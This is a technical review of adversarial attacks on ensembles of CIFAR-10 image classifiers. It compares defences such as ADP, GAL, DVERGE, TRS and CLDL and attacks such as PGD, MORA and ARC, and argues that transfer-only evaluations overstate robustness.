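The determinant is 1 when the vectors are all at right angles and 0 when two members divide their leftover probability in the same proportions. It has no effect by itself. Pang and colleagues prove that with $\alpha=0$ the best solution is the ordinary hard label, because the determinant depends only on the proportions among the wrong classes and not on how much probability they get in total. The entropy term is what keeps some probability on the wrong classes. With $K$ classes and $M$ members, the best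 value for the correct class satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\bar p_y}=\frac{\alpha}{M}\ln\frac{(K-1)\,\bar p_y}{1-\bar p_y}.$$

For three members, ten classes and $\alpha=2$, the values used in the main experiments, this gives about 0.59. Label smoothing with a weight of 0.46 has the same target. The determinant term then divides the wrong classes among the members, so that each member gives about 0.14 to each of its own three classes and nothing to the other six. In effect, ADP trains every member on a different soft label. As with label smoothing, though, the formula applies only to the training images.

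GAL, or gradient alignment loss, works on gradients instead of predictions. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, argued that two members are open to the same changes when their losses rise in the same direction. Let $g_m$ be the gradient of member $m$'s loss with respect to the image. They add to the usual training loss a multiple of

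$$\mathrm{GAL}=\log\sum_{a<b}e^{\cos(g_a,g_b)},$$

a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine between any two gradients. The cosine is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Some geometry shows both the promise of this idea and its danger. If $M$ gradients of equal length are at right angles, a step along their sum raises each member's loss only $1/\sqrt M$ times as fast as a step along that member's own gradient. With eight members that is 35%, so an attacker who has to fool all of them really does face a harder task, at least close to the image. But GAL keeps rewarding lower cosines beyond that point. For gradients scaled to unit vectors $u_m$,

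$$\Big\|\sum_m u_m\Big\|^2=M+2\sum_{a<b}\cos(g_a,g_b)\ge 0,$$

so the average cosine cannot fall below $-1/(M-1)$, and when it gets there the vectors sum to zero. An attacker following the summed gradient would then have no direction to go in, although each member would be as easy to fool as before. The ideal that GAL trains towards is therefore also a case of gradient masking.

Gradients at the original image are also a poor guide to gradients elsewhere in the allowed region if they change direction quickly from point to point. According to *LOTOS* (2024), a later paper on training robust ensembles, TRS (2021) addresses this by requiring the members' gradients to change slowly as the image changes, as well as to be misaligned.

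DVERGE trains members on each other's weaknesses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, take two training images, for example a frog $x_s$ and a ship $x$, and alter the frog slightly until one member's internal activations resemble those for the ship. With $f_i^l$ for the output of layer $l$ in member $i$, the altered image is

$$x'_i=\arg\min_{\|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|f_i^l(z)-f_i^l(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

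A person still sees a frog in the image, but member $i$ will probably classify it as a ship. The other members then train on this image with the label "frog". Yang and colleagues call the first step distillation, but it involves no soft labels. Member $i$ never trains on the images made against it, so it keeps its weakness while the others are trained not to share it.

Yang and colleagues tested how well three of these methods reduce the weaknesses that members share, using three-member ensembles and changes of 0.03. Of the adversarial examples that fooled one DVERGE member, only 3 to 6% fooled another. The figure was 60 to 70% for ADP and above 80% for two of the three GAL members. ADP and GAL therefore changed the quantities in their formulas but left most of the shared weaknesses in place.

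### Longer attacks break ADP

Pang and colleagues tested ADP on CIFAR-10 using PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. An ordinary ensemble of three kept 23.4% accuracy, while ADP kept 48.4%. With the entropy term alone, the ensemble kept 43.2%, so about four-fifths of the gain came from the part of ADP that resembles label smoothing. This makes the gain suspect, because short PGD runs also greatly overestimated the robustness of single networks trained with label smoothing.

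Their PGD took ten steps, each a tenth of the limit. The steps can move a pixel value by the full 0.01 only if they all go in the same direction, so the attack has little room to correct a step in the wrong direction. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attack had stopped too early. One warning sign was that ADP seemed to beat adversarial training. Pang and colleagues had measured 31.0% accuracy for ADP and 27.8% for an adversarially trained ensemble under an attack like PGD but without the random start, with changes of 0.02.

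Tramèr and colleagues took the published weights of the strongest ADP ensemble and improved the attack one piece at a time:

| Attack at 0.01 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD as in the original test | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts per image | 7% |
| Boundary attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Boundary attack, repeated | 0% |

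The boundary attack instead starts with a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original until the change is small enough.

None of these attacks exploits the fact that ADP is an ensemble. Tramèr and colleagues found no term in its training loss that seemed likely to mask gradients, so they ran standard attacks on the averaged probabilities and made sure the attacks converged. Most of ADP's reported robustness therefore came from weak testing. The 7% of images that withstood 250 steps from three starting points suggest that the gradient was also poor in places, a problem that is much larger in other ensembles.

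### How a confident member drops out of the gradient

If three members assign probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 to the correct class in a two-class problem, their average is 0.38. An attacker can therefore make the ensemble wrong by fooling only the third member.

Now suppose that on the original image the third member gave the correct class 0.9999, while the other two were already at 0.55. The average was then 0.70. With two classes, each member's probability depends only on its margin $k_m$, and the gradient of the average is

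$$\nabla_x\bar p_y=\frac13\sum_{m=1}^{3}p_m(1-p_m)\,\nabla_x k_m .$$

The factor $p_m(1-p_m)$ is 0.2475 for each of the two uncertain members and 0.0001 for the confident one, so the softmax shrinks the confident member's contribution about 2,500 times more than either of the others'.

This can do harm because a confident member may still be easy to fool. High confidence does not mean that the margin falls slowly as the image changes. Suppose the third member's margin is 60 times as sensitive as the others'. To take that member's confidence from 0.9999 to 0.05, the attacker must lower its margin by about 12. The attacker could instead push both other members below 0.25 by lowering each of their margins by 1.3. Because the third member is so sensitive, fooling it takes only about a sixth as large a change to the image, so it is the better target. Yet even with the factor of 60, it contributes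 only 2.4% as much to the gradient as either of the others, so it will seldom determine which way PGD moves a pixel value.

### How MORA attacks the combined output

Yu and colleagues built MORA, the model-reweighing attack, to recover such signals. Among these cases, it is the fullest example of an attack designed for how an ensemble combines its members.

MORA starts from each member's logits, before any softmax or vote. It computes a margin $k_m$ for each member and, in the same way, a margin $k_E$ for the ensemble from the combined scores. Here $\hat y$ is the wrong class with the highest score.

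Each member then gets a weight equal to its effect on the ensemble's margin:

$$\lambda_m=\frac{\partial k_E}{\partial k_m}.$$

When the ensemble averages its members' probabilities, member $m$ contributes $q_y-q_{\hat y}$ to the ensemble's margin, where $q=\mathrm{softmax}(z_m/\tau)$ and $\tau$ is a temperature like the one in distillation. As the logit of class $\hat y$ rises, $q_y$ falls at the rate $q_yq_{\hat y}/\tau$ and $q_{\hat y}$ rises at the rate $q_{\hat y}(1-q_{\hat y})/\tau$. Adding the two rates and dividing by the number of members gives the formula in the first row below.

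| Combination rule | Weight while $k_m>0$ |
|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | $\frac{1}{\tau M}\,q_{\hat y}(1+q_y-q_{\hat y})$ |
| Majority vote | The same formula, with $q$ as a soft substitute for the vote |
| Averaged logits | 1 |

A member that is already wrong gets a weight of zero, so the attack turns to those that are still right.

The weights depend strongly on the temperature. With two classes and $\tau=1$, they are 0.165 for a member at 0.55 and 0.00007 for the one at 0.9999. These are the softmax factors from the example, up to a constant, so an attack that used them would still neglect the confident third member. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues report using $\tau=5$ for averaged probabilities, which changes the weights to 0.033 and 0.016. The third member's weight is then about half that of each of the others, and its 60-fold sensitivity makes it dominate the direction of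 the attack.

An attack on a majority vote needs the soft substitute because a hard vote has no slope to follow. Dividing the logits by a small $\tau$ before the softmax pushes the result close to 0 or 1, as in a real vote, but also flattens it. For a two-class member with a margin of 2, the slope is about $4\times10^{-8}$ at $\tau=0.1$ and about 0.05 at $\tau=10$. The higher temperature approximates the vote poorly but gives the attack a usable slope. Yu and colleagues give $\tau=0.1$ in their main text and $\tau=10$ in the appendix.

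An attack can defeat an ensemble even if it only approximates how the ensemble combines its members' outputs. Tramèr and colleagues attacked EMPIR, a defence in which three networks with different numerical precision vote on the class. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities. They knew this average could favour a different class from the vote, but the attack still cut the voting ensemble's accuracy to 1.5% at changes of 0.031.

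MORA next mixes the weighted member logits with the ensemble's own output $z_E$. Its loss is cross-entropy on the mixture:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{CE}}\Big(\beta\,\mathrm{norm}\big(\textstyle\sum_m\lambda_m z_m\big)+(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{norm}(z_E),\;y\Big),\qquad \mathrm{norm}(z)=\frac{z}{z_y-z_{\hat y}}.$$

The attack treats the weights and the denominator as constants when it computes the gradient. Dividing by the margin sets each part's margin to exactly 1, so the outer cross-entropy cannot flatten out, however confident the ensemble is. If a part's margin is already negative, the attack drops that part.

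The ensemble's own output has to stay in the mixture because fooling a member does not always fool the ensemble. In the example, once the third member falls to 0.49, it is wrong and its weight drops to zero. But the average is still 0.53, so the ensemble is still right. The second part of the loss keeps pushing the third member down.

MORA runs PGD with momentum on this loss. Its first step is twice the permitted change, and the steps shrink smoothly towards zero over 100 iterations. It tries five values of $\beta$ from 0 to 1. A stronger version then targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn. This version uses up to 1,400 iterations per image in total, compared with about 4,900 for AutoAttack.

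Yu and colleagues also added these components to PGD one after another. On a GAL ensemble of eight members with averaged probabilities, plain PGD left 54.6% accuracy. Momentum and stopping at the first success reduced this to 50.5%, the shrinking steps to 37.2%, and adding the members' logits to 30.5%. Normalising the logits, reweighting the members and aiming at each class lowered it by only about one percentage point apiece, to a final 27.4%. Most of the drop came from the better step schedule and direct access to the members' logits. The reweighting that gives the attack its name matters more for majority votes. On an eight-member DVERGE ensemble that voted, it lowered accuracy from 54.3% to 47.2%.

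### What the attack left standing

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ensembles that average probabilities. The first four columns of figures are for changes of 0.01, and the last two are for the strongest version of MORA with larger changes.

| Defence and members | Nominal | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA | MORA, 0.02 | MORA, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 | 29.1% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
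| GAL, 8 | 56.3% | 53.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| TRS, 8 | 23.6% | 18.0% | 16.5% | 15.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE, 3 | 47.4% | 44.5% | 30.6% | 25.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE, 8 | 59.6% | 59.1% | 56.7% | 55.6% | 16.9% | 2.3% |

Yu and colleagues describe the nominal figures as self-reported or reproduced, but these do not always match the original papers. Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% for three ADP members under their own PGD attack. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested GAL only with transferred attacks and five members, so the 56.3% cannot come from their paper. The columns for PGD, AutoAttack and MORA are safer to compare, because Yu and colleagues ran all three attacks on the same networks.

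For ADP, these columns confirm what Tramèr and colleagues had found. A PGD attack with 500 iterations lowered accuracy nearly as far as the stronger attacks did, and MORA lowered it barely further than AutoAttack. For GAL, the same PGD attack barely moved accuracy from the nominal figure, but AutoAttack lowered it by another 16 percentage points, and MORA by 10 more. An evaluation with AutoAttack alone would have overstated GAL's robust accuracy by more than a third. TRS lost little accuracy between AutoAttack and MORA, but it had little left after AutoAttack, and its accuracy on clean images was only 73%, compared with about 92% for the others.

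The results for three DVERGE members show most clearly why low transfer between members is a poor guide to the ensemble's robustness. With changes of size 0.03, examples that fooled one member fooled another only 3 to 6% of the time. At the same size, MORA fooled the whole ensemble on every test image it had originally classified correctly, and PGD on the combined output fooled it on all but 1.4% of them.

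Yu and colleagues found that fooling three of eight members was usually enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and two when it averaged logits. Majority voting was the least robust of the three rules under MORA for most of the ensembles, even though the attack must fool at least half the members. With voting, GAL's eight-member ensemble fell from a nominal 55.4% to 20.2%, and ADP's three-member ensemble fell from 41.6% to 0.3%. Voting had looked strong for ADP mainly because weaker attacks had no useful gradient.

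### Why averaging logits narrows the gap between attacks

If the ensemble averages logits, no softmax is applied to the members' outputs before they are combined. The gradient of the combined margin is then the average of the members' gradients, at least while they share the same strongest wrong class. In the example above, the third member's gradient would enter at full strength, 60 times that of the others. An attack that uses only the combined output therefore has nearly all the information that MORA gets from the members separately. The cross-entropy loss still contains a softmax, but AutoAttack's rescaled margin loss already avoids the problem it causes.

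The results fit this explanation. The last row is a related defence for CIFAR-100, called PDD+DEG, which also trains members to have misaligned gradients.

| Defence and members, at 0.01 | Averaged probabilities: AutoAttack | Averaged probabilities: MORA | Averaged logits: AutoAttack | Averaged logits: MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GAL, 8 | 37.5% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 30.7% |
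| DVERGE, 3 | 30.6% | 25.3% | 37.0% | 36.8% |
| DVERGE, 8 | 56.7% | 55.6% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| PDD+DEG, 3 | 9.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

With averaged logits, AutoAttack and MORA agree to within about a quarter of a percentage point. For ADP, even the nominal accuracy is only 3.4% with averaged logits, compared with 29.1% with averaged probabilities. The members are of the same kind and were trained the same way in both cases, so ADP's apparent robustness depended heavily on the attacker having to work through the softmax.

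Averaging logits does not remove all masking. On the eight-member GAL ensemble, accuracy was still 53.7% under PGD, far above the 30.9% under AutoAttack. PGD's fixed step size was the obstacle. When Yu and colleagues changed only the step size, starting large and then shrinking it, accuracy dropped from 50.7% to 31.4%. GAL's loss probably has many small bumps near the image where an attack with fixed steps gets stuck, but a large first step can jump over them. This second kind of masking comes from how the members were trained, and no combination rule removes it.

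Averaging logits also gives a different classifier from averaging probabilities, so accuracy measured for one does not carry over to the other. For DVERGE, averaged logits were more robust under every choice of members. With three members, accuracy under MORA was 36.8% with averaged logits and 25.3% with averaged probabilities. Masked gradients probably don't explain the difference, because PGD, AutoAttack and MORA all gave nearly the same result for averaged logits. The published results for all four defences used averaged probabilities, which for DVERGE seems to have been both less robust and harder to test.

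### What DVERGE's small drop means

With eight members, DVERGE's accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 55.6%. This is good evidence that its score at 0.01 did not come mainly from masked gradients. Attacks that work in quite different ways found nearly the same set of vulnerable images, and with averaged logits, PGD, AutoAttack and MORA differed by only half a percentage point. Accuracy also fell steeply as the permitted change to each image grew, as expected when gradients lead attacks to the adversarial examples that exist.

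The agreement is at a limit of 0.01, about a third of the standard 8/255, and is not evidence of robustness to larger changes. At 0.02 the same ensemble keeps 16.9%, and at 0.03 it keeps 2.3%. Yang and colleagues had described its white-box robustness as "still quite low", which they expected because DVERGE spreads weaknesses among the members without removing them. The drop is also small only for the ensemble of eight. The nominal figure was 22 percentage points too high with three members and 16 points too high with five. A better attack may also lower the 55.6% further.

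The result also doesn't support soft labels, because DVERGE does not use them. Its members learn hard labels on images altered by up to 0.05 or 0.07, and Yu and colleagues think this explains why it held up better than the others. They see it as similar to adversarial training, except that each member trains on images made against the other members. DVERGE took about five times as much computation to train as ADP. ADP is the only one of the four defences that softens what its members learn, and it had almost no accuracy left at 0.01 with any number of members they tried.

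## CLDL: an ensemble with learned soft labels, tested by transfer

CLDL uses an extra model that learns a soft label for each image while the ensemble trains, whereas in ADP soft labels are a side effect of the training loss. Wang and Liu (2022), in *Adversarial Ensemble Training by Jointly Learning Label Dependencies and Member Models*, report that CLDL resists black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the model's weights, better than earlier ensemble defences. Its scores are high, but they all come from attacks computed on a different ensemble. GAL, DVERGE and TRS also score well against such attacks, but they lose most of their accuracy when an attacker targets them directly.

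### How CLDL makes its soft labels

Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same probability, whatever the image shows. Wang and Liu wanted labels that reflect how classes relate to each other, so that a cat that looks a bit like a dog gets more probability for "dog" than for "truck". They use a label confusion model, a small network that learns a representation of each class and compares it with the features an ensemble member extracts from the image. Mixing these similarities with the hard label gives the soft label. Because each member extracts different features, the same image can have a different soft label for each member.

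Let $t_m(x)$ be the soft label for member $m$ and $p_m(x)$ the member's prediction. Training lowers the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(t_m\,\|\,p_m)=\sum_k t_{m,k}\log\frac{t_{m,k}}{p_{m,k}}.$$

This is zero when the prediction matches the soft label exactly. The label confusion model learns at the same time as the members, so it could reach zero by copying a member's prediction, even a wrong one. The hard label in the mixture prevents this by tying the target to the correct class.

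The derivative of the divergence with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_{m,k}-t_{m,k}$, which is zero when the two are equal. As with label smoothing, this limits a member's confidence only on the training images.

Two more terms make the members differ. In outline, training minimises

$$\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(t_m\,\|\,p_m)-\alpha\,D(t_1,\dots,t_M)+\beta\sum_{a<b}\big|\cos(g_a,g_b)\big|,$$

where $D$ stands for how much the members' soft labels differ, $g_m$ is the gradient of member $m$'s loss with respect to the image, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each term.

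The term with $D$ conflicts with the original purpose of the soft labels. If a cat looks like a dog, every member should learn that, but the term rewards some members for learning that it looks like something else. As in ADP, the hope is that attacks will transfer less well between members that disagree about the wrong classes.

CLDL's gradient term resembles GAL's but uses the absolute value of the cosine, so it is lowest when the members' gradients are at right angles. GAL's term instead favors gradients that point in opposite directions and can therefore cancel. Gradients at right angles don't cancel, so an attacker can still use their sum. With three members, fooling all of them would then take a change about 1.7 times as large as fooling one, provided the gradients are equally long and the losses are roughly linear. That would help, but only to a limited extent, and because CLDL averages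 its members' probabilities, an attacker rarely has to fool all of them.

### What the test measured

Wang and Liu computed their adversarial examples on an ensemble with the same architecture as CLDL but no defence. Each attack took 10 steps, with a step size of one fifth of the permitted change. They then ran CLDL on the resulting images and counted how many it still classified correctly. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

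On CIFAR-10, a CLDL ensemble of three members kept about 92% accuracy under PGD with changes of 0.01, and 71% with changes of 0.04, but the attack never used CLDL's weights, gradients or outputs. The larger change is about 10/255, slightly more than the standard limit, and 71% would be a strong result for an adversarially trained network under a direct attack. The paper has a section headed "White-box Attacks", but it reports no white-box results.

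A rough calculation shows how much that can matter. Let $g$ be the gradient of the ensemble's margin, and suppose the margin changes along a straight line. A direct attack with limit $\varepsilon$ lowers it by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. A transferred attack moves each pixel value in the direction that suits the other ensemble. If that direction is also right for a share $a$ of the gradient, counting each pixel value by the size of its gradient, the margin falls by

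$$\varepsilon\,(2a-1)\,\|g\|_1 .$$

With $a=0.6$, the transferred attack does only a fifth as much damage as a direct one. An image that barely withstands a transferred change of 0.04 would then be misclassified after a direct change of just over 0.008. A defence can therefore raise its score either by moving its decision boundary away from the images or by turning its gradient away from that of an ordinary ensemble, but only the first protects it from an attacker who has the weights.

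The strength of the attack is also hard to judge, because Wang and Liu give neither CLDL's accuracy on clean images nor an undefended ensemble's accuracy under the same attack. Yang and colleagues reported both in their tests of DVERGE. An undefended ensemble of three models kept 9.6% accuracy under their transferred attacks with changes of 0.01, so those attacks were clearly strong enough to defeat an ensemble without a defense.

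Their test was also much stricter. They made 30 altered versions of each image, using three undefended ensembles, several attack methods and two losses, with 100 steps each. An image counted as correct only if the defended ensemble classified all 30 versions correctly. ADP's accuracy was 20.9% on this test and GAL's was 76.6%, compared with 46.2% and 92.4% on Wang and Liu's. Each group trained its own ensembles, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference. Yang and colleagues' GAL ensemble classified only 88.3% of clean images correctly, which is lower than the 92.4% Wang and Liu reported for GAL under attack. Either Wang and Liu's ensemble was more accurate on clean images or the two groups counted their test images differently, but we can't tell which without Wang and Liu's clean accuracy.

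### The gradient term does most of the work

Wang and Liu also varied the two diversity terms and found that pushing the soft labels apart helped only when the gradient term was on. With the gradient term off, accuracy at 0.04 stayed near 46 to 47% however strong the soft-label term was. Turning the gradient term on raised accuracy to 67%, and strengthening the soft-label term then raised it to 71%.

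This fits the result for ADP, whose members favoured different wrong classes but still shared most of their weaknesses. The comparison concerns how different the members' labels are, so it doesn't show what soft labels do by themselves. The natural control would be a CLDL ensemble trained on hard labels with the same gradient term.

The term that accounts for most of the gain also has a poor record under direct attack. *TRS* (2021) uses the same absolute cosine, but adds a second term that keeps the members' gradients small throughout a neighbourhood of each training image. A theorem in the paper explains why the second term is needed. It limits the probability that one targeted change, of l2 length at most $\varepsilon$, fools two members $F$ and $G$:

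$$\Pr[\text{both fooled}]\le\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big)-\beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the members' average losses on clean images, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss either member has for the attacker's target class. $B$ is the greatest length of the members' gradients, $S$ is the highest cosine between them, and $\beta$ (unrelated to CLDL's weight) is how fast a gradient can change. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive.

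Making two parallel gradients perpendicular lowers $S$ from 1 to 0 and the bracket from 2 to 1.71. Shortening both gradients by 15% would have the same effect. If the gradients are long or change quickly, the denominator becomes negative at any angle, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The experiments in *TRS* agree with this. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under direct attacks.

| Training | One step, change of 0.02 | PGD, 50 steps, change of 0.01 |
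|---|---|---|
| Gradient angle only | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| Angle, and small gradients at the training images | 35.8% | 15.7% |
| Angle, and small gradients around the training images (TRS) | 44.2% | 50.5% |

The ensemble trained only on the gradient angle kept more than half its accuracy against a single-step attack, but lost all of it to a multi-step attack limited to half as large a change. Its gradient at the original image was evidently a poor guide to where the adversarial examples were. CLDL adds soft labels to this training method, but no term that controls the gradients around an image. Since soft labels gave single networks little protection against strong attacks, it would be surprising if they made up for the missing term.

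### The same defences under transferred and direct attack

Wang and Liu tested four other defences alongside CLDL, and Yu and colleagues attacked the same four directly with MORA. Both groups used CIFAR-10, three-member ensembles and perturbations of 0.01.

| Defence | Transferred PGD | Direct attack with MORA |
|---|---|---|
| CLDL | about 92% | not reported |
| GAL | 92.4% | 0.5% |
| DVERGE | 89.4% | 25.3% |
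| TRS | 88.1% | 7.6% |
| ADP | 46.2% | 0.3% |

GAL did about as well as CLDL on the transferred attack, but it had almost no accuracy left under the direct one. GAL ranked first of the four under transfer, while DVERGE kept far more accuracy than the other three when MORA attacked the combined output.

The two columns come from different training runs, and for TRS the difference is large. The version that Yu and colleagues trained was only about 70% accurate on clean images, and its 7.6% accuracy under MORA is far below the 50.5% that *TRS* reports under direct PGD. Some of that gap may be because MORA is the stronger attack, but some must be because the ensemble is weaker. So the fall from 88.1% to 7.6% probably exaggerates the effect of switching to a direct attack.

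Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by running both kinds of attack on ensembles from the same training runs. Their direct attack was PGD with 50 steps and five random starts. These figures are again for three-member ensembles and changes of 0.01.

| Defence | Transferred attacks | Direct PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 1.1% |
| ADP | 20.9% | 9.3% |
| GAL | 76.6% | 9.3% |
| DVERGE | 83.2% | 37.4% |
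| Adversarial training | 76.3% | 69.1% |

GAL and adversarial training score almost the same under transfer, but under direct attack GAL keeps 9.3% and adversarial training keeps 69.1%. A transfer score in the seventies can therefore accompany either very little robustness or a good deal of it. The same is true at the larger change, where CLDL scored 71%. Adversarial training kept 70.9% there under transfer and 36.1% under direct PGD, while DVERGE fell from 30.7% to 0.4%.

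CLDL's results don't establish where it falls on this scale. They show that adversarial examples for an ordinary ensemble often fail on it, which is useful if attackers have nothing better to work with. But CLDL shares its gradient term with a method whose accuracy direct PGD reduced to zero, and its score at 0.01 matches GAL's. A direct attack would most likely cause a large drop, probably to well below half its reported accuracy at 0.01. Measuring the drop would take an experiment that the final version of the paper, from May 2023, doesn't include, although MORA had shown how to run one six months earlier.

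An attacker without CLDL's weights could mount a stronger attack than the one Wang and Liu tested. Their code is public, so the attacker could train a separate CLDL ensemble and compute the examples on that. When Yang and colleagues tried this with other defences, GAL's accuracy at 0.04 fell from 23.2% to 3.7% and DVERGE's from 30.7% to 7.6%. But ADP's accuracy at 0.01 rose from 20.9% to 34.7%, so examples made on ADP copies transferred less well than those made on ordinary ensembles. A thorough transfer test would therefore use examples made on copies of the defence as well as on ordinary ensembles.

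### How to attack CLDL directly

The label confusion model takes no part in CLDL's predictions, so an attacker can ignore it. After training, the ensemble averages its members' probabilities to give $\bar p(x)$. This average is deterministic and differentiable, so the attack needs neither a differentiable substitute for a vote nor averaging over random draws.

The attacker should use the hard label rather than reuse the training loss, which measures divergence from the soft labels. On an image that a member has learned well, $p_m$ is close to $t_m$, so the gradient of the training loss, $p_{m,k}-t_{m,k}$, is close to zero and barely guides the attack. Worse, the divergence also grows if the member becomes *more* certain of the correct class, because the wrong classes then get less probability than the soft label gives them. An attack could therefore raise this loss steadily without coming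 closer to an error.

For each wrong class $j$, a suitable loss to raise is

$$L_j(x')=\log\bar p_j(x')-\log\bar p_y(x')+\frac{c}{M}\sum_m\big(z_{m,j}(x')-z_{m,y}(x')\big).$$

The first two terms compare the ensemble's own probabilities for class $j$ and the correct class, and their difference is positive exactly when class $j$ has the higher probability. The sum uses the members' logits, so a confident member still contributes its full gradient. This should matter less for CLDL than for ensembles trained on hard labels, whose members tend to be more confident. But CLDL's members may not stay at the confidence set by their soft labels once the image changes.

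The attacker should try several values of $c$, including zero. With a large $c$, the logits of a member that is already badly wrong keep adding to the loss, so the attack may spend steps on that member needlessly. MORA avoids this by giving such members a weight of zero, and a sum with MORA's weights can replace the plain sum. Whichever loss is used, the attack succeeds only when $\bar p$ is highest for a wrong class.

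The choice of step size may matter as much as the loss. PGD with fixed steps got stuck on the loss produced by GAL's gradient term, and CLDL's similar term could cause the same problem. The attack should therefore begin with large steps and shrink them, start from several random points and aim at each of the nine wrong classes. An image should count towards robust accuracy only if the ensemble classifies it correctly after every run. One could test whether the learned soft labels themselves add any robustness by running the same attack on an ensemble trained with $\alpha=\beta=0$ and on another trained on hard labels with the gradient term kept.

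## Ensembles that answer at random

ADP, GAL, TRS, DVERGE and CLDL combine the predictions of every member, so the attacker works against one fixed output. A randomised ensemble answers each query with the prediction of one member picked at random. This changes what counts as a successful attack, so an attack that targets the whole ensemble can still be the wrong one. The ensembles below do not train on soft labels, but one that did would have the same problem if it answered at random.

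### One member for each query

The case for random answers comes from game theory. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers is more robust. Their proof assumes that the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering images. The mixture pairs a classifier with a second one that resists attacks on the first, so each attack works only part of the time.

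If the ensemble uses member $m$ with probability $\alpha_m$, its expected accuracy on an altered image $x'$ is

$$A(x')=\sum_m \alpha_m\,\mathbf{1}[c_m(x')=y].$$

The attacker looks for the allowed image that makes $A$ as low as possible. Robust accuracy is the average of these minimum values over the test images. If the ensemble has two members that are equally likely to answer, a change that fools only one of them leaves an accuracy of 50% on that image.

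Pinot and colleagues built such a mixture with boosted adversarial training (BAT). They trained one network adversarially, then gave a second network ordinary training on adversarial examples computed against the first. The ensemble used the first network 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported 55% robust accuracy, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

Their attack ran PGD for 100 steps on the average of the members' losses, weighted by the exact probabilities, but a high average loss doesn't guarantee a low $A$.

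### When the averaged loss points nowhere

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that this attack can fail even on two linear classifiers. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker can move the image a distance $t$ along one direction, with $|t|\le 2$. The two members are equally likely and have opposed gradients, with margins of $1+t$ and $1-t$. Both are right at $t=0$, and moving further than 1 in either direction fools one of them. The averaged cross-entropy loss is

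$$L(t)=\tfrac12\log\!\big(1+e^{-(1+t)}\big)+\tfrac12\log\!\big(1+e^{-(1-t)}\big),$$

and its slope is

$$L'(t)=\frac12\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{1-t}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{1+t}}\right).$$

At $t=0$ both fractions equal 0.27 and the slope is zero, so PGD never moves from there. The accuracy measured with PGD is therefore 100%, but the true accuracy is 50%.

This example proves the point, but it depends on the attack starting exactly where the gradients cancel. At $t=0.1$ the slope is positive, so PGD starting there climbs to $t=2$ and fools a member. With a random start, the attack would therefore almost always succeed.

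Dbouk and Shanbhag also illustrate a failure that no starting point can fix. Suppose the members' gradients are at right angles, with margins of $0.8-u$ and $0.8-v$, and the attacker can choose any $u$ and $v$ with $u^2+v^2\le 1$.

| Change $(u,v)$ | Margins | Averaged loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0.65 | 100% |
| (1, 0) | −0.2 and 0.8 | 0.58 | 50% |

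The averaged loss is highest at the change in the top row, which fools neither member. An attack that finds this maximum therefore misses the change that works. For linear members, Dbouk and Shanbhag show that each PGD step on the averaged loss is the same as a step against a single linear classifier. That classifier's weights are a mixture of the members' weights, and it may not be in the ensemble.

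Whether this matters depends on how the ensemble combines its members' outputs. If the same two members averaged their probabilities, the ensemble would classify the image correctly after every allowed change, and the top row would be the attacker's best attempt. The attack's objective therefore has to match how the deployed ensemble decides. The attacker has to push the average over the boundary when the ensemble averages probabilities. When the ensemble draws a member at random, the attacker has to fool members with the highest possible combined chance of being drawn, and bringing the others close to an error doesn't help.

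Dbouk and Shanbhag observed this mismatch on a BAT ensemble, where versions of PGD that were better at raising the averaged loss were slightly worse at fooling the ensemble. Accuracy was 61.1% under PGD without a random start, 62.8% with one random start, and 63.0% with ten random starts when the attack kept the perturbation with the highest loss.

An earlier paper, *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019), showed that attacking the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. It also showed that finding the best attack is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers, when the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data. Practical attacks therefore have to approximate the best one.

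### How ARC attacks one member at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag's approximation is ARC, short for "attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers". It works as follows:

1. Start from the original image and go through the members, beginning with the one the ensemble uses most often.
2. Treat the current member as linear near the current image. For each class $j$ other than the class $c$ that the member now chooses, estimate the distance to the boundary. For an l-infinity limit this is $\zeta_j=(z_c-z_j)/\|\nabla_x(z_c-z_j)\|_1$. Choose the nearest boundary.
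3. Add a push towards that boundary to the change already made in this round, and rescale the result to the permitted step size $\eta$.
4. Compute the expected accuracy $A$ on the resulting image. Keep the new change if $A$ has not risen.
5. After visiting every member, start another round from the new image.

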